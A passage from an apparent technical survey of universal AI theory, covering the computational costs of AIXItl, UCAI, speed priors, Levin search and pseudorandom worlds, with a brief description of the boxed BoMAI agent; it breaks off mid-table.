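| Time per cycle | $2^l \cdot t$ |

The time per cycle no longer includes a factor for planning. Each policy does its own planning within its $t$ steps and can search as selectively as a good chess program. With $l = 30$ and $t = 10^6$, a cycle takes about $10^{15}$ steps, or 12 days at a billion steps per second.

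*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a thesis, gives much lower time and space requirements for AIXItl, of order $t$ and order $l$ respectively. Those figures resemble the limits on a single policy, but AIXItl runs up to $2^l$ policies and has to store their work tapes between cycles.

The setup takes far longer than a single cycle. A proof about a policy has to include the policy, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. Even if $l_P$ were only 100 bits, the search would take about $10^{34}$ steps, or 400 million billion years at a billion steps per second. AIXItl would have to act for some $10^{19}$ cycles to spend as much time acting as it spent on the setup. Hutter accepts that this limits how meaningful the time per cycle is in practice.

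A more basic weakness is that the theorem compares ratings, and a high rating doesn't guarantee that AIXItl will earn the reward. Suppose a policy correctly rates itself at 10 in one cycle, based on a reward that would arrive much later. In the next cycle it rates itself at 0, which the rules allow. If no other policy can justify continuing the plan, AIXItl may switch to a policy with a rating of 1 and never collect the 10. Neither rating was too high, because each describes what would happen if AIXItl followed that policy to the end.

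Hutter raises the related problem that a policy may steer the environment into a situation only it can handle, so that another policy can take over only at a natural break. His example is chess, where it is hard to continue another player's strategy mid-game but easy to replace the player before the next game. He expects little trouble in environments that consist of separate episodes.

AIXItl's need for proofs also excludes some good policies. A policy may find good actions quickly but take too long to justify them with a high rating. Hutter doubts that these two tasks are ever wholly separate beyond a certain level of complexity, but he grants that the justification may not translate into a good estimate of future reward. Other policies may have honest ratings that the formal system can't prove honest, or can prove honest only with a proof longer than $l_P$.

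### Slow environments still count

AIXItl limits its policies, but the value $V^{p\xi}$ in its honesty condition uses AIXI's full mixture, in which environments of any length and running time keep their weight. A page on the forum LessWrong describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses of length $l$ that run for less than time $t$. A commenter on the post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* similarly says that AIXItl's prior rules out any universe whose program is longer than $l$. These descriptions fit the agent based on $\xi^{tl}$ instead.

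For example, take an environment that spends a trillion steps per cycle on a calculation, throws away the result, and then gives a reward of 1 if the agent has pressed a certain button. When $t$ is one million, $\xi^{tl}$ excludes this program because it runs for too many steps. But a short proof can show that the calculation has no effect on the reward. A policy that always presses the button can therefore include this environment's weight in its rating without running the program.

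Hutter makes the same point with the digits of π, which a short program can calculate slowly and a longer program can calculate quickly. Shorter programs have more weight in the mixture. If the two programs provably give the same output, a policy can run the longer, faster one and use the shorter one's weight.

This works only when there is a shortcut. A policy has $t$ steps to compute its rating, and it can count an environment's rewards only if it establishes that the environment fits the history so far. Suppose that each percept depends on the result of a trillion-step calculation that can't be done any faster. No policy that has to do the calculation itself can then check in time whether the environment fits the history. The environment keeps its weight in the definition of $V^{p\xi}$, but in practice it can't raise any policy's rating.

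Breaking RSA encryption is an example of a task with a short description and no known fast method. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public number, but decrypting it requires that number's two prime factors. A short program can decrypt messages by searching for the factors, but the search is extremely slow. AIXI learns to decrypt from very little data because it has unlimited time. AIXItl needs a policy that can decrypt in $t$ steps. Hutter writes that a long enough setup would in theory find the factors once and for all, but that no practical amount of setup time would be enough.

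This changes the result of the closure test. AIXItl is computable, so some program describes a world that runs a copy of AIXItl as the agent's opponent, and the full mixture gives that program positive weight. The value that AIXItl's policies estimate therefore includes worlds that contain AIXItl, whereas AIXI gives no weight to a world that contains another AIXI and shows its moves.

AIXItl gains little from this. The copy takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps to choose a move, and a policy has only $t$ steps to predict it. Unless there is a shortcut, every policy has to treat the copy's moves as unknown and can claim only the reward it would get whatever the copy does. The convergence theorem doesn't help, because it applies to the full mixture's predictions, which AIXItl never calculates. AIXItl can reason in detail only about the worlds that some fast policy can. The size asymmetry remains,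 but it is now between AIXItl and its policies.

### Could AIXItl be one of its own policies?

AIXItl would be no larger than the policies it compares if it could be one of them. To qualify, it would have to meet the limits on length and time and have a short proof that it never overestimates its own expected reward.

AIXItl's own program fits within the length limit $l$ once $l$ is large enough, provided that $t$ and $l_P$ are not astronomically large. The fixed part of the program, which checks proofs and runs policies, would exceed a limit of $l = 30$ in any ordinary programming language. But if that part took 10,000 bits, a limit of 11,000 would leave ample room, because writing down the number 11,000 takes only 14 bits.

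The time limit prevents AIXItl from running a full copy of itself as one of its policies. With $l = 30$ and $t = 10^6$, each policy may use a million steps per cycle, but AIXItl needs about $10^{15}$. If AIXItl were on its own list, step 3 would stop the copy after the first billionth of its work and give it a rating of 0. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because AIXItl must allow every policy $t$ steps, so its own cycle always takes about a billion times $t$. With $t = 10^{15}$, for example, a cycle would take about $10^{24}$ steps.

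AIXItl runs only policies that have passed the proof test, but in the algorithm as Hutter wrote it, the computation time per cycle still grows in proportion to $2^l \cdot t$, because many useless policies pass. Consider programs that begin with an instruction to loop forever, followed by arbitrary bits that never run. Such a program never outputs a rating, so it never overrates itself, and the proof of this is short. If the instruction takes $c$ bits, about $2^{l-c}$ programs within the length limit begin with it. As long as $l_P$ leaves room for the proofs, AIXItl runs each of these programs for the full $t$ steps in every cycle. For a fixed $c$, their total running time is proportional to $2^l \cdot t$, though this does not rule out a cleverer search.

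AIXItl might also fail the honesty test. In the example of the abandoned plan, AIXItl reported a policy's rating of 10 and then switched policies. The rating was honest for the policy that supplied it but too high for AIXItl, which earned less after the switch. A version that belonged to its own list would therefore need to be faster and to use a different rule for rating itself.

Hutter concedes that AIXI and AIXItl seem only to have turned the problem of AI into a computational one. He still considers this progress, because the other general systems he knew of either made further assumptions about the environment or were not clearly universally optimal.

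### An agent without either limit

Katayama (2019) showed in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* that an agent can be computable without limiting the length or running time of its environments. He calls this agent UCAI, for Unlimited Computable AI. Like the LessWrong page, he describes AIXItl as limiting its environments, so he is actually comparing UCAI with the agent based on $\xi^{tl}$.

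Katayama identifies three obstacles to computing AIXI. Some environments never finish a cycle, there are infinitely many environments, and the values the agent has to compare are real numbers with infinitely many digits.

Katayama removes the first obstacle by writing environments in a language whose programs always finish each cycle, though they can take an extremely long time. A simple example is a language in which every loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. His own examples are typed lambda calculi, languages whose type systems rule out endless computation. The language he uses can simulate any Turing machine that has a fixed time limit, so UCAI's class contains everything that $\xi^{tl}$ contains, for every choice of $t$ and $l$.

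The other two obstacles are less serious than they look. Longer programs have less weight and rewards are bounded, so after enough short programs have run, all the remaining ones together can't change the leading digits of an action's value. Ordinary binary digits cause a technical difficulty, because a program that adds two numbers digit by digit may never be able to determine whether the first digit of the sum is 0 or 1. For example, one third is 0.010101… in binary and one sixth is 0.001010…, and their sum is exactly one half, which can be written as 0.1000… or 0.0111…. Katayama therefore also allows the digit −1, so the program can output a digit early and correct it with later ones.

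His first theorem is that UCAI's action values are computable to any precision. This is stronger than limit-computability, because the digits are final as soon as they appear.

Choosing the best action can still go wrong if two actions have exactly the same value, because comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama avoids ties by changing the weight of each program $q$ very slightly:

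$$\xi_2(q) = 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big(1 - \delta\, d_q\big)$$

Here $d_q$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant such as $2^{-64}$. For every action $b$, the class contains a program that reproduces the history so far and then gives the highest reward forever if the agent's next action is $b$, and the lowest reward forever otherwise. The random part of this program's weight affects the value of $b$ differently from the values of the other actions, so an exact tie between actions has probability zero. It follows that, with probability one, the entire agent is computable, including its choice of action. This is Katayama's second theorem, which assumes that the agent has a source of perfectly random bits.

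If UCAI has a deadline, it can choose at random among the actions that are tied for best at the precision it has reached. Katayama argues that UCAI would use its time better than AIXItl because it can skip longer programs whenever shorter ones are enough to determine the choice. He also thinks requiring every cycle to end is a minor restriction, since an environment can still contain a computer that runs forever, provided it does only a finite amount of work in each cycle. But he grants that UCAI has to simulate the environment many times per cycle, and that it is unnatural to assume the agent's computer is as parallel as the world around it.

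### Why UCAI is outside its own class

UCAI is a computable agent whose class has no fixed limit on length or time, but a standard argument about terminating languages suggests that the class does not include UCAI. To run every program in its language, UCAI needs an interpreter, a program that takes the code of any other program and runs it. If the language contained its own interpreter, it would also contain a program that takes any program's code, runs that program on that code, and reverses the answer, as in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. Given its own code, this program would have to return the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

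This argument depends on how the language represents programs. *fuelled self reducer* (2025) recounts that Bauer proved a version of it for System T, a terminating language, assuming that programs are encoded as numbers. But *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, by Ding and Zhang, discusses a 2016 result in which Brown and Palsberg built a self-interpreter for F-omega, another terminating language. The existence of an interpreter therefore can't settle the question for every language.

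The diagonal argument shows that no program in UCAI's class can calculate UCAI's mixture. Suppose a program in the language could calculate the mixture's probabilities to any required precision. One could then write the mixture's adversary in the same language, and it would belong to UCAI's class because it would always finish each cycle. But a mixture can't have its own adversary among its hypotheses, and small errors in the calculated probabilities don't change this. The representation of programs doesn't matter, because the mixture takes a history as input and returns a probability.

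The actions of a UCAI that looks only one cycle ahead are also outside the class, for the same reason Leike and Hutter gave for AIXI's uncomputability. If the class contained an environment that runs a copy of the agent and rewards the agent only for departing from the copy's choice, the agent would eventually have to depart from its own choice, which is impossible.

The agent based on $\xi^{tl}$ exceeds its environments by a factor that one can write down, but UCAI has no such factor. Suppose a program in the language with fixed loops could calculate an upper limit on the time UCAI's mixture needs for any given history and precision. A loop with that many repetitions could then calculate the mixture, so the mixture would belong to the language. It doesn't, so no program in the language can calculate such a limit. This rules out limits of $2^n$, $2^{2^n}$ and even a tower of $n$ exponents,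 where $n$ is the length of the input.

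## Speed priors: which worlds they learn and how long they take

A fixed time limit excludes every environment that runs too long, however simple. UCAI has no such limit, but no program in its language can bound its running time. Speed priors are a compromise that gives every program some weight, but less the longer it runs, so a predictor can stop once the slower programs can no longer change its answer much. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in *The Speed Prior* (2002). Most proven results about these priors concern predictors of bit sequences, not agents.

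### Running every program at once

Schmidhuber defined his prior through an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, FAST starts every program $p$ of length $|p| \le i$ bits from the beginning and runs it for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 3, for example, the two one-bit programs get four steps each, the four two-bit programs get two each, and the eight three-bit programs get one each. The programs of each length get eight steps in total, so the phase takes 24. In general, phase $i$ takes $i \cdot 2^i$ steps, and the first $k$ phases together take $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$.

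A program's budget doubles with every phase, so each program eventually gets enough time for any output it can produce. If $p$ takes $t$ steps to output a string $x$, it first succeeds in phase $|p| + \log_2 t$, rounded up. One extra bit of length therefore delays a program by one phase, and so does doubling its running time. The smallest such sum over all programs for $x$ is the string's Kt complexity, a measure due to Leonid Levin:

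$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to output $x$. Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, gives phase $i$ a weight of $2^{-i}$ and each program within the phase a weight of $2^{-|p|}$:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \,\to_i\, x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The inner sum covers the programs that output $x$ in phase $i$, including those that go on to output more.

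A speed prior is an assumption about the world as well as a way to save computing time. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) justified the penalty on time by assuming that a machine with limited resources generates everything we observe. He postulated that all the strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute should together have a prior probability at most inversely proportional to $t$. He concluded that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, should come from a fast pseudo-random generator that nobody has discovered yet, and that large-scale quantum computing should not work well.

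FAST runs every program, including copies of itself. A copy runs much more slowly than the original, but the slowdown depends mainly on the length of FAST's code. A short program can therefore run every computable world, including worlds that themselves run every computable world. Working out which program produced the data is harder.

### Counting length twice or once

Filan and colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

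$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \,\to\, x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Length counts twice because a longer program succeeds in a later phase, which has less weight, and also has less weight within that phase. They proposed a second prior that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \,\to\, x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

A 10-bit program that outputs some string in 1,000 steps gets a weight of about one in a thousand in AIXI's kind of mixture, about one in a million in $S_{Kt}$, and about one in a billion in $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

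Both priors satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate. For $S_{Kt}$ the proof takes one line. Any program for a string that needs more than $t$ steps has a weight below $2^{-|p|}/t$, and the terms $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1, so all such strings together get at most $1/t$. (The sum counts a string and its continuations only once.)

It takes at least $n$ steps to output $n$ bits, so all the strings of $n$ bits together get at most $1/n$ of the prior. The rest goes to sequences that end sooner. Schmidhuber accepted this consequence for the universe, and put the probability that it will last $2^n$ times longer than it already has at no more than $2^{-n}$. A predictor can largely ignore this lost probability because it only has to compare the two possible next bits.

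### How many errors the predictors make

Suppose a program $p$ generates the true sequence and takes $t(n)$ steps to output the first $n$ bits. $S_{Kt}$ gives those bits a probability of at least $2^{-|p|}/t(n)$. As with an ordinary mixture, every wrong guess means that this probability has shrunk by at least half. The number of errors in the first $n$ bits is therefore at most

$$|p| + \log_2 t(n)$$

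For $S_{\text{Fast}}$ the limit is $2|p| + \log_2 t(n)$. If $p$ has 10 bits and takes 1,000 steps per output bit, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor makes at most 40 errors in the first million bits and at most 60 in the first trillion. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the figures are 50 and 70. Solomonoff's mixture makes at most 10 errors on the same sequence, however long it runs. When $t(n)$ is a polynomial, both speed priors' limits grow in proportion to $\log n$, as Filan and colleagues proved.

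Counting only errors, slow worlds are not much harder to learn than fast ones, because the limit on errors grows with the logarithm of computation time. The limit is about 40 higher for a world that needs a trillion steps per bit than for one that needs a single step per bit.

Filan and colleagues proved a more general theorem for $S_{Kt}$ that also covers random sequences. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution, and suppose it is estimable in polynomial time, meaning that some polynomial-time program can calculate its probabilities to within a constant factor. Let $L_n(\mu)$ be the expected total loss over $n$ predictions of someone who knows $\mu$, where each prediction costs between 0 and 1. Then

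$$L_n(S_{Kt}) - L_n(\mu) \;\le\; 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n(\mu)\, D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n)$$

Here $O(\log n)$ means at most a constant times $\log n$, where the constant depends on $\mu$. Even someone who knows the distribution can't predict fair coin tosses, so $L_n(\mu)$ may grow in proportion to $n$. If it does, the extra loss grows no faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the extra loss per prediction tends to zero.

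In the proof, a random sequence $x$ is the output of a decoder, which works much like a program that unpacks a compressed file. The decoder contains a method for calculating $\mu$ and reads a code of about $\log_2(1/\mu(x))$ bits to produce $x$. The decoder and code together form a program for $x$, so $S_{Kt}(x)$ is at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial.

The same argument fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ because the code's length counts twice. For $n$ tosses of a fair coin, the code has about $n$ bits, so the argument gives a lower bound of only about $2^{-2n}$ on the sequence's probability, instead of $2^{-n}$. This bound is too weak to limit the loss usefully. Filan and colleagues suspect the theorem is false for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ but left the question open.

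### What a prediction costs

Both priors are computable to any required relative accuracy $\varepsilon$. Filan and colleagues gave these upper limits on the time, as a function of the number of bits $n$:

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| On any sequence | exponential | doubly exponential |
| On a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

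As the adversarial sequence shows, neither prior is computable in polynomial time on every sequence.

To approximate $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$, the predictor runs FAST for $k$ phases and adds up the weights of the programs that output $x$. The remaining phases can add at most $2^{-k}$. The predictor can stop when this remainder is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total.

Suppose that the data come from a 10-bit program that took $f(n) = 1{,}000$ steps, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. FAST first runs this program to the end of the data in phase 20, after about 40 million steps. But the program has only $2^{-10}$ of that phase's weight, so the later phases could still outweigh it. It takes ten more phases to rule this out and another four to reach the required accuracy. The 34 phases take

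$$2^{35} \cdot 33 + 2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second could run the program itself in a microsecond, but it would need 19 minutes to approximate the prior.

For a 20-bit program that runs just as fast, the predictor may need 54 phases and $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ steps, or about 60 years. Ignoring smaller factors, the time is proportional to $2^{2|p|}$. This is polynomial time, because $|p|$ stays the same as a given sequence gets longer, but the constant is enormous. The time-limited mixture has a factor of $2^l$ that depends on a limit set in advance. The speed prior improves on this because its factor depends on the program that generates the data, so simple worlds take less time to predict.

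$S_{Kt}$ is much harder to approximate than $S_{\text{Fast}}$. After $k$ phases, FAST has not tried any program longer than $k$ bits, and there are so many of these programs that their combined weight may be as high as $1/(k+1)$. The limit on the remainder therefore falls only in proportion to $1/k$. Getting it below one in a million takes 20 phases for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and about two million for $S_{Kt}$. In the example with the 10-bit program, the same method would need 20,480,000 phases for $S_{Kt}$, and the number of steps would have more than six million digits. $S_{Kt}$ has the better guarantee for random sequences, but only $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has a polynomial-time method for the sequences it learns.

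Prediction also requires the probability of the bit that does not come next. Filan and colleagues bound this probability from below using a program that runs $p$ until it has output $n$ bits and then adds whichever bit is required. Encoding $n$ in the program takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. Since $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts length twice, these extra bits divide the program's weight by $n^4$ and multiply the limit on the predictor's running time by $n^4$. If a world takes $n^2$ steps to produce $n$ bits, the limit for its predictor is therefore roughly $n^6$ steps.

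### A world that contains the predictor

Speed priors pass the closure test only in part. The size asymmetry disappears in the sense that the prior gives positive weight to the program that generates the $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predictor's adversarial sequence, however slow that program is. The prior even gives weight to programs that take far longer than the predictor, which needs at most exponential time. The predictor can leave such programs unfinished because their total weight is too small to affect the result.

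No mixture can dominate its own adversary. An ordinary mixture dominates every hypothesis it includes, because each keeps a fixed prior weight, so it can't include the adversary. A speed prior can, because it divides each hypothesis's weight by $t(n)$, the time needed to compute the first $n$ symbols, which grows as the sequence gets longer. If $t(n)$ is a polynomial, the weight shrinks slowly enough for the predictor to learn, but the adversary's weight shrinks much faster.

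The limit on errors shows how fast. On its adversarial sequence, the predictor makes $n$ errors in $n$ bits, so $n \le 2|p| + \log_2 t(n)$, where $p$ is now the adversary's program. It follows that

$$t(n) \ge 2^{\,n - 2|p|}$$

The adversary spends nearly all of this time running the predictor, so the predictor takes exponential time on this sequence. If the predictor only approximates the prior, the base of the exponential is slightly less than 2, but the time is still exponential.

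Once a world takes $2^n$ steps to produce $n$ bits, the limit allows an error on every bit, so it is useless. Filan and colleagues illustrate this with the distribution of fair coin tosses, which gives every string of $n$ bits a probability of $2^{-n}$. No other distribution can give a string more than $2^n$ times that probability, yet the coin-toss distribution predicts nothing. For worlds of intermediate speed, the guarantee weakens gradually. If a world takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps to produce $n$ bits, the limit is about 1,000 errors in the first million bits, plus the constant for the program's length.

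A slow world can still be easy to predict if a fast program produces the same output, because the limit on errors then depends on the fast program's running time. But no general guarantee covers worlds that take exponential time, and the predictor can fail completely in a world that contains it, as the adversary shows. Filan and colleagues remark that Solomonoff's mixture and the speed priors all predict the sequences of some computability class, "and therefore none are in that class". For speed priors, this class is much smaller than the set of programs with positive weight.

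### Vovk's predictor with a fixed polynomial

A polynomial-time predictor is possible if one fixes in advance a polynomial limit on the time needed to compute the environment's probabilities. *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences* (Vovk, 1989) proves this for sufficiently simple distributions. As Filan and colleagues describe the result, one first chooses two functions, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. A distribution is simple if a universal machine can calculate the probability of any $n$-bit string in at most $\gamma(n)$ steps while reading at most $\alpha(n)$ bits of a program. If $\alpha$ is logarithmic, $\gamma$ is polynomial, and both are computable in polynomial time, then some polynomial-time predictor works for every simple distribution.

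The logarithm keeps the number of candidates manageable. If $\alpha(n)$ is $3\log_2 n$, there are $n^3$ ways to fill in the bits that the machine may read. At $n = 1{,}000$, that is a billion candidates. With $\gamma(n) = n^2$, each can take a million steps, so trying them all takes about $10^{15}$ steps, roughly the same as one cycle of AIXItl with $l = 30$ and $t = 10^6$. But the number of steps grows only polynomially with $n$.

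Vovk's predictor is outside the class it learns, because the sequence adversarial to it can also be computed in polynomial time but exceeds the limits that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set. Choosing a larger polynomial doesn't change this. Speed priors cover every polynomial at once, but their predictors can't run in polynomial time on every sequence. Some recent work in complexity theory also fixes the limit in advance, such as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), which covers predictors based on the output of a universal machine that receives $t$ random bits and has a time limit set by $t$.

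### Agents that use a speed prior

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber described an agent called AIS, which is AIXI with the speed prior in place of Solomonoff's mixture. He stated that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the speed prior dominates the true environment.

This condition excludes every environment that is certain to continue forever, even one that always returns the same percept. All percept sequences of $n$ bits together get at most about $1/n$ of the speed prior, but such an environment gives them a total probability of 1. To dominate the environment, the speed prior would have to give them at least some fixed positive fraction of that probability for every $n$, and $1/n$ eventually falls below any such fraction. Schmidhuber's condition does hold for data drawn from a similar speed prior, such as one defined on a different machine.

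The theorems of Filan and colleagues avoid this problem because they allow the fraction to shrink polynomially, for example as $1/n$. But they apply to a predictor whose guesses don't affect what comes next, and neither paper proves a limit on the reward an agent loses by using a speed prior. Such an agent could accurately predict what follows the actions it takes and still fail to explore, as AIXI can.

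Planning would add to the computing time. An agent must evaluate many futures that will never happen, and even if the real history is fast to compute, an imagined continuation may have no short program. Filan and colleagues' method for one wrong bit should also work for $h$ bits if those bits are written into the program. Each extra bit would then multiply the limit on the running time by about four. For a fixed planning horizon, the time would remain polynomial in the length of the history, but it would grow exponentially with the horizon.

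Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, looked for a faster way to calculate the speed prior and proposed an agent called AIXIq that would use it. Their first quantum algorithm gives a quadratic speedup, which at best would reduce a factor of $2^{2|p|}$ to $2^{|p|}$. The second gives an exponential speedup but a cruder approximation. Its error can be larger than the result unless one repeats the calculation many times, because the probabilities are often very small. Catt and Hutter think that an exponential speedup for the prior itself is unlikely. Large quantum computers also won't work well if Schmidhuber's assumption about physics is right.

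*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, a 2026 paper, compares what several priors imply about whether more computing time will reveal a shorter description of some data. The speed prior is the most conservative, because it gives almost no probability to a shorter description that takes much longer to find. An agent that relied on it would have little reason to keep searching for a slow but simple explanation of its observations.

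*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, whose prior penalises memory instead of time. BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise its reward only within the current episode, which ends when the door opens. Its prior multiplies the weight of a world-model by a constant below 1 for every cell of memory the model uses during an episode. This penalty is meant to make the agent safer. A model that also tracks the effects of the agent's actions outside the room should need more memory, so the prior favours models in which the outside world does not change until the episode ends.

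Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. Unlike the theorems about speed priors, this result guarantees a level of reward, but it doesn't reduce the computing that the agent needs. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. Cohen and colleagues write that to satisfy this assumption, BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many other models, which makes it "extremely intractable".

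## Whether the exponential overhead can be avoided

AIXItl takes about $2^l$ times as long to run as the policies it compares, and the bound on the speed prior's running time also grows exponentially with the length of the program it has to find. The diagonal argument doesn't require factors this large, so a method cleverer than trying every program might avoid them. Whether such a method exists depends on an unsolved problem in cryptography.

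### From a huge factor to a huge constant

Leonid Levin published a general search method in 1973 for problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, and stops at the first correct answer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the limit on its running time as

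$$2^{\ell(p)} \cdot \text{time}_p^+(x)$$

where $\text{time}_p^+(x)$ is the time $p$ takes on input $x$, including the check. This holds for every program $p$ that solves the problem, and nobody has to know which one is best. If a 20-bit program needs one second, Levin search needs at most 12 days. For a 40-bit program that is just as fast, the limit is 35,000 years.

The overhead factor is the reciprocal of the right program's share of the search time, so a search that gives promising programs larger shares will find them sooner. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies Levin's guarantees to large language models in place of a universal Turing machine. But the shares can't add up to more than 1, so if $2^k$ programs are equally likely to be the right one, their average share is at most $2^{-k}$, however good the model is.

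Hutter's own algorithm doesn't need a quick check, because it uses proofs instead. It takes a formal specification of a function and an input $x$, and runs three processes at once:

1. The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that a program $p$ computes the specified function within some time limit $t_p(x)$, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
2. The second also gets 10%. It calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the current input and keeps track of the lowest.
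3. The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, and switches whenever a better program has turned up.

For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Its 80% share of the computation time lengthens the run by a factor of 1.25, and restarting with doubled limits lengthens it by a further factor of up to 4. The second term is the time spent calculating the time limit, which for many practical problems is small compared with the time spent running the program. The first term has no factor of $2^{\ell(p)}$ because the algorithm spends most of its time on a single program.

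The exponential search remains in the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$. For a proof of $n$ bits, $c_p$ is about $40 \cdot 2^{n+1} \cdot n^2$, which is about $10^{36}$ steps for a proof of only 100 bits. But $c_p$ doesn't depend on the input, so it stops mattering once the inputs are large enough. The standard method of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ steps. If there is an undiscovered method that takes $n^2 \log n$ steps, and a proof that it works, then Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that method on huge matrices.

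The algorithm could never be on its own list, because that would require a formal proof of its correctness. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with the observation that such a proof would also prove the consistency of the proof system, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Hutter later described this algorithm as a way to avoid AIXItl's factor of $2^l$ by accepting an even larger additive constant. However, it only matches the fastest program that provably computes the same function, so it will be slow if every program for universal prediction is slow.

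### Worlds with a secret seed

Cryptographers have a candidate for a kind of world that every fast predictor fails to learn. It starts from a one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, no polynomial-time program can find any input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) recounts that one-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time program can reliably tell from coin tosses.

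A world could output such a string bit by bit from a secret seed of $k$ bits. Its program, the generator plus the seed, runs fast and is only a constant longer than $k$ bits. A mixture over all possible seeds gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, so it makes at most $k$ errors. If $k$ is 128, the mixture makes at most 128 errors, but it has to run the generator on $2^{128}$ seeds, which would take about $10^{22}$ years at a billion seeds per second.

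A much faster predictor would break the generator, whose output, by definition, no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a polynomial-time program could guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time, one could run it on an unknown string and count its correct guesses. It would be right about half the time on coin tosses and more often on the generator's output, so one could tell the two apart by the count.

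So if one-way functions exist, no universal predictor has an overhead that is polynomial in $l$. The overhead could still be smaller than $2^l$, since a factor such as $2^{\sqrt{l}}$ also outgrows every polynomial. The result is consistent with the polynomial running time of the speed prior $S_{\text{Fast}}$, because that running time includes a constant that is exponential in $k$.

The pseudorandom world can take far less computation to run than the predictors that fail to predict it. These predictors could easily simulate the world if they had the seed. An agent that uses much more computation than its world may therefore still be unable to learn it.

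Prediction is hard on average, not only in the worst case, so any given fast predictor fails for nearly all seeds. Each particular seed does have a fast predictor, which is one with that seed built in.

An enormous setup, like the one in Hutter's algorithm, doesn't help if the world draws its seed afterwards. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses a common definition of one-way functions that covers this case because it allows the attacker a polynomial amount of extra information for each input length, however long that information took to compute.

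Settling for a longer program than necessary to explain the data doesn't help either. *The program is still there* (2026) considers pseudorandom strings of $N$ bits, each of which has a fast program of only about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of $N/2$ bits. For a string of 10,000 bits, the two program lengths would be about 100 and 5,000 bits.

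Unlike a sequence predictor, an agent can experiment. But a pseudorandom function can be used to build a world that is hard to learn even through experiments. The agent's action is the function's input, and the world returns the output computed with a secret key. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that a learner can't learn such functions in polynomial time even if it chooses the inputs, because predicting the outputs for new inputs would let it distinguish the function from a truly random one.

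### Enough data, too little time

Hutter gives RSA encryption as an example of a task that AIXI can learn but AIXItl can't in practice. It shows the difference between lacking data and lacking computing time. The public number determines its two prime factors, so no data are missing, and an agent can produce as many pairs of plain and encrypted text as it wants. But a time-limited agent could have millions of these pairs and still not know the factors.

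If $l$ is large enough, one of AIXItl's policies has the factors of the RSA modulus written into its code and can check them with a single multiplication. But the factors in common RSA keys have 1,024 bits each, so AIXItl would have to run on the order of $2^{1024}$ policies per cycle.

A large quantum computer could break RSA by factoring quickly, but quantum computers probably can't avoid the exponential overhead in general. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves a similar limit for quantum algorithms that predict sequences of quantum states. The proof assumes that one-way puzzles exist. These are a quantum counterpart of one-way functions in which even checking an answer may be slow.

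A learner can sometimes save time by making more errors. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, studied a learner that sees a stream of data points and has to predict a label for each. An unknown process generates the points in polynomial time, and a fixed rule from a simple class determines the labels. Let $T$ be the number of points, $K$ the length of the shortest program for the process, and $d$ the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how rich a class of rules is. Apart from constant factors, they found two options:

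| | Running time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | exponential in $T$ | $d \log T + dK$ |
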